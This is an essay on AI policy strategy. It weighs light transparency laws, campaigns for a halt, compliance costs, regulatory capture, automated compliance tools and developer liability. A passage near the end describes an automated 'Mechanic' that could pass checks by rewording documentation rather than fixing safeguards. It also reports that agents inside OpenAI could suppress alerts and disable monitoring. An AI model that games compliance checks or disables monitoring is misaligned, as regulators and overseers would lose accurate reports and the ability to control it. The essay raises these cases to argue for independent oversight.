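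Other reviews support his caution. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, another meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.17 between making the small request first and getting agreement to the large one, even under the best conditions. An effect of that size is small but not negligible. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that would mean about 58% agreed after a small request and about 42% without one. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, helps explain why results vary. The first request sets off several psychological processes at once. For instance, people like to be consistent, but they also resist feeling pushed.

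However, these experiments concern individuals, who are a poor model for a legislature. A legislature's members change, interest groups lobby them between votes, and those who opposed the first law don't feel bound by it. The record of actual AI laws is better evidence, though it is short and mixed. Illinois built on California's text, while New York weakened its own bill to match California's.

Weak laws could also cause what Dickens calls regulation fatigue, where politicians feel the existing rules are enough. Survey experiments on climate policy found a similar effect. When participants could choose only between a carbon tax and nothing, 70% supported the tax. When they could also choose a "nudge" that signed households up for green electricity by default, support for the tax fell to 55%. Support fell similarly among graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy.

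The researchers also found a way to prevent the drop. In a later experiment, 60% of participants supported the tax after considering the nudge, but 72% did if they had first learned how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge did not fall. Advocates who celebrate a light law can do the same by saying how much risk it leaves.

### The campaigns for a halt

Strong limits on AI gained prominent supporters after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and again called for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

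Team Human, a campaign led by YouTube creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" on its website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. It wants to track specialised AI chips, restrict how and when companies build new models, and set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, has promised to deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators claim more than 300 million subscribers between them, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube* (2026) cautions that this is not a count of unique people or of signatures.

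Diario TI also distinguishes between two demands. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Team Human endorses, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Pacing the Frontier, which 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed by 6 October, calls for the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI down, which someone could favor without wanting to use the tools yet.

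The best reply to this position is that a halt is also a rule that developers would have to comply with. Officials would need to know where the chips are, distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones, and find out when a company cheats. Companies would also be more tempted to break a halt than to break California's law, because a developer that secretly kept training could overtake everyone who had stopped.

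Governments are not ready to verify an AI treaty. Team Human exaggerates in saying that companies are racing with "no oversight", but the EU's AI Office is thinly staffed even for its present rules. An office that has never checked a developer's computing power figures would struggle to verify a treaty. Dickens accepts much of this, since he thinks a ban will need some regulations along the way. Light rules are therefore most useful to someone who wants a halt when they give governments practice in inspecting and measuring, and least useful when they only produce documents.

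### What compliance costs and who can pay

Kudon also objected to the cost of the Illinois bill. He called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, which would have to spend scarce capital on compliance instead of improving their products.

Good estimates of what AI rules cost are hard to find. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, collects cost figures from other fields. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for the EU's AI Act, as do Marino and Lane.

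| Estimate | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $55 billion | Initial compliance with California's consumer privacy law, for all companies together | The state's own estimate |
| About a third of available apps | Apps that left Google's app store because of the EU's data protection law | Economists' working paper |
| 1.34% of labour costs | An average firm's spending on regulatory tasks of all kinds | One academic paper |
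| €7,500 | Assessing one high-risk AI system under the AI Act | Estimate from 2021 |
| Up to €400,000 | Complying with the AI Act, for some types of system | Estimate from 2024 |
| Up to 17% of a project's cost | Complying with the AI Act | Estimate from 2021 |

The AI Act figures differ by a factor of more than 50, partly because they measure different things. Marino, Hunter and colleagues present the 17% as the assessment's share of a project's cost, while Marino and Lane apply it to compliance as a whole. The second reading is more plausible, because a €7,500 assessment would be 17% of the cost only for a project of about €44,000. The 2021 estimates also predate the Act's final text by three years.

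None of these figures measures what a frontier developer spends on complying with SB 53 or the EU code's safety chapter. Frontier developers can probably afford the paperwork. A bill of €400,000 would be about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 20% for a start-up with €2 million. For the largest developers, delays and skilled staff time are likely to cost more than the paperwork.

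That attention may detract from safety. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post, argues that regulations will almost certainly be misdirected and will then reduce effective safety work. If a safety team of 50 people spent a fifth of its time on reports that nobody used, it would lose the equivalent of ten researchers. The objection is weaker where the law requires tests that a careful team would have run anyway.

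### Evidence of capture

A second worry is capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies might welcome costly rules that would burden their smaller rivals more.

There is good evidence that companies influence the content of frontier AI laws. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of New York's audit requirement to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. In Illinois, trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed audits, arguing that they were premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Schweikert lists Anthropic among those whose recommendations and requests shaped the amendments.

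The evidence that these laws help large firms against small ones is much weaker. Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so its law imposes costs on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on start-ups. In New York, industry pressure made the rules lighter for the largest companies, which is also regulatory capture but is a reason for firmer rules.

A voluntary scheme provides a better example of concentration. In August 2026 the White House met leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about how the government would review frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the result. Small companies can plan for a published statute, but a private understanding gives an advantage to the companies that took part in the discussions.

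Size thresholds address most of the concern about start-ups, but legislators have to keep them up to date. Kudon argued that companies adapting other developers' models could fall under the Illinois definition of a frontier developer, and that $500 million in revenue is "not that much money" in such a fast-growing industry. The problem with the definition is limited because most duties also depend on revenue. The problem with the revenue threshold is real, though a company with $500 million in revenue can usually afford an auditor.

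As training costs fall, thresholds based on computing power could come to cover much smaller companies. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If that cost halved every two years, it would fall to $12.5 million by 2029. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Another option is to base the threshold on a company's spending on AI research and computing, which would also cover a rich start-up that has no revenue yet.

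### Letting AI do the compliance work

AI may itself make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, written by people who generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, predicts that future systems will be able to run safety tests, monitor for incidents, write transparency reports and track changes in the law. Small companies would benefit most, because they could buy a service instead of hiring a department.

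Marino and Lane sketch how this might work. A program they call the Inspector checks an AI system for breaches. If it finds too many errors in a training dataset, for example, it alerts a second program, the Mechanic, which cleans the data. The Inspector then checks again, and the process repeats until the system passes.

Some duties would still cost as much as before. Software can't guard a data centre or replace human testers where the law requires human judgement. It also can't shorten a waiting period, such as a six-month delay before a developer may distribute a model's weights.

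### When should automated duties begin?

Legislators could take advantage of falling compliance costs by passing a law now that takes effect only once software can do most of the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* calls this an automatability trigger. Its example is a bill that would fine people for exporting a model's weights without authorisation if the model makes it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do most of the testing for that ability, and many smaller firms couldn't afford them.

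Under the sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every regulated firm for no more than $10,000 per model and give a summary that people could easily review. It could wrongly flag at most 1% of safe models and wrongly pass at most 1% of dangerous ones.

Even with those error rates, people would still need to review the doubtful cases. Suppose firms tested 1,000 models, of which ten were dangerous. A test that only just met the standard would wrongly flag about ten safe models, as many as the dangerous ones it caught. It would also have nearly a 10% chance of missing at least one dangerous model (1 − 0.99^10), and a single missed model could be enough for a catastrophe.

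The more serious risk, which the paper acknowledges, is that models gain the dangerous ability before a test for it exists. The law would then not yet apply, because the software was still not cheap enough, while people were already exporting the weights. A trigger also gives some companies a reason to delay, since the developers best able to build the test might be the ones the law would regulate, and they could postpone their own duties by not building it. A fixed date after which the law applies regardless would limit both problems. Triggers are much better suited to duties where a late start would only be an inconvenience, such as standardised reports, than to protections against mass casualties.

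### Can AI judge compliance?

Marino and colleagues tested whether language models could assess compliance with the AI Act as lawyers would. They used one model to write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring. Three people with legal training read each extract and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the system complied with a particular article. Ten models then did the same task.

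The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Other models were too lenient. One, o3 mini, rated 54% of the extracts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its agreement with the experts got worse.

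All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but the test's main limits would remain. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, partly because no court had yet interpreted the Act, so there was no firm right answer. The test also used documents about invented systems. A model that assesses a safety framework as well as a lawyer can determine whether the framework covers what the law requires, but not whether the developer gave outside testers the three weeks it promised.

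Automation could therefore make symbolic compliance very easy. The loop that Marino and Lane propose ends when the Inspector judges the system compliant, and a Mechanic that can edit documentation might get that result by improving the description of a safeguard instead of the safeguard itself. The Inspector would need evidence that the Mechanic can't alter, such as access logs held by someone else. Independence matters even more for frontier developers, since OpenAI has found that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer shouldn't rely on copies of a model to certify that the same model is under control.

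### Make developers pay for harm

Supporters of liability would put less emphasis on developers' documentation and more on making them pay when something goes wrong. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, the appeal is that liability gives companies a reason to find "the most effective means" of reducing the harms they could be sued for. Some campaigners go further. A March 2026 declaration, reported in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, calls for criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm.

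Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, and a safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance. If the developer must pay for all the damage, the safeguard saves it an average of $2.5 million a year (0.005 × $500 million), so it will buy the safeguard without being ordered to. A well-written framework would save the developer nothing unless it made an accident less likely.

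Insurance can make developers pay for that distant risk every year. If an insurer expects to pay $5 million a year in claims for the unprotected model and $2.5 million for the protected one, it can offer a lower premium to a developer that installs the safeguard. The insurer also has a better reason than a paid auditor to check that the safeguard works, because it loses its own money if the safeguard fails.

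The current frontier laws largely avoid this approach. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act barred private lawsuits and capped penalties at a level unlikely to ruin a company, which Salib counts in their favour. Illinois legislators amended their bill to make clear that it creates no civil liability. Injured people can still sue under older law, but the new statutes give them little help. A supporter of liability would see these limits as the laws' main defect.

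Liability works badly for catastrophes, however, because a company can't lose more than it has, and in the worst cases nobody would survive to sue it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model that could cause $2 trillion in damage. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of this by 0.1 percentage points is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $100 million to the company, because the most it can lose is $100 billion. If the safeguard costs $500 million a year, the company will refuse it, although the benefit to society would be four times the cost.

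Insurance also has limits, because insurers would cap their payments for AI catastrophes or exclude them altogether, and they have no history of such events from which to set a price. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor operators to carry insurance and has capped their liability for an accident. Under later amendments, operators share losses that exceed their own cover. Congress kept safety rules alongside these provisions, and reactors still need a licence and regular inspections.

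For smaller harms, liability has some advantages over compliance. It can cover a chatbot that injures people one at a time, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, and it doesn't require legislators to foresee each danger. But someone who sues has to show which model caused the harm and what the developer knew. Incident reports and audits required by compliance rules can supply that evidence. The two approaches therefore support each other, unless the law lets compliance rule out liability. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* raises the possibility that proper use of an approved compliance tool could conclusively prove reasonable care and so block negligence suits. Developers would then have much less reason to fix a danger the tool had missed.

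### Which positions fit together

Many people hold several of these positions at once. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces part of the March declaration, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The declaration also calls for off-switches, executive liability, honest descriptions of what models can do, and independent oversight of highly autonomous systems. Audits and transparency laws try to provide something close to those honest descriptions and independent oversight.

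Real conflicts arise over particular clauses. A light law is hard to build on if it forbids states or the agencies of later legislatures from going further. Giving compliant companies immunity from lawsuits defeats the purpose of liability. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years shouldn't accept a trigger that might delay a safeguard for four years. Someone worried about costs, by contrast, can support every measure that has a sensible size threshold and public rules.

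| Position | Advice to an advocacy group | Advice to a developer's safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules first | Back the bill that can pass, resist clauses that block stricter ones, and use what companies disclose to argue for the next law | Write commitments specific enough to check, and tell officials which required tests were useful |
| Strong limits | Spend most staff time on limits and ways to verify them, and endorse light bills only when no stricter one is at stake | Practise stopping a training run, and work out how an outsider could confirm that it had stopped |
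| Lower costs | Ask for size thresholds, common reporting forms and published rules | Automate routine reports first, and keep people for decisions about release |
| Liability and insurance | Oppose immunity for companies that pass an audit, and propose compulsory insurance | Fix known dangers before they cause harm, and keep records of the reasons for each decision |

A group that can't decide between the positions can work on measures that would serve several of them. Independent checks on computing power would help enforce current thresholds and any future ban. Whistleblower protection helps both regulators and people who sue. Audits would help insurers set premiums. A duty to publish a framework is less widely useful because it does little for anyone who wants a halt or compensation.

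Individual skills and contacts matter as well. Dickens admits his arguments are far from definitive and thinks people in policy jobs should decide mostly based on their own situation. A lawyer who has worked with legislators in Sacramento for ten years can probably do more by fixing California's definition of a critical safety incident than by starting work on a treaty with China.
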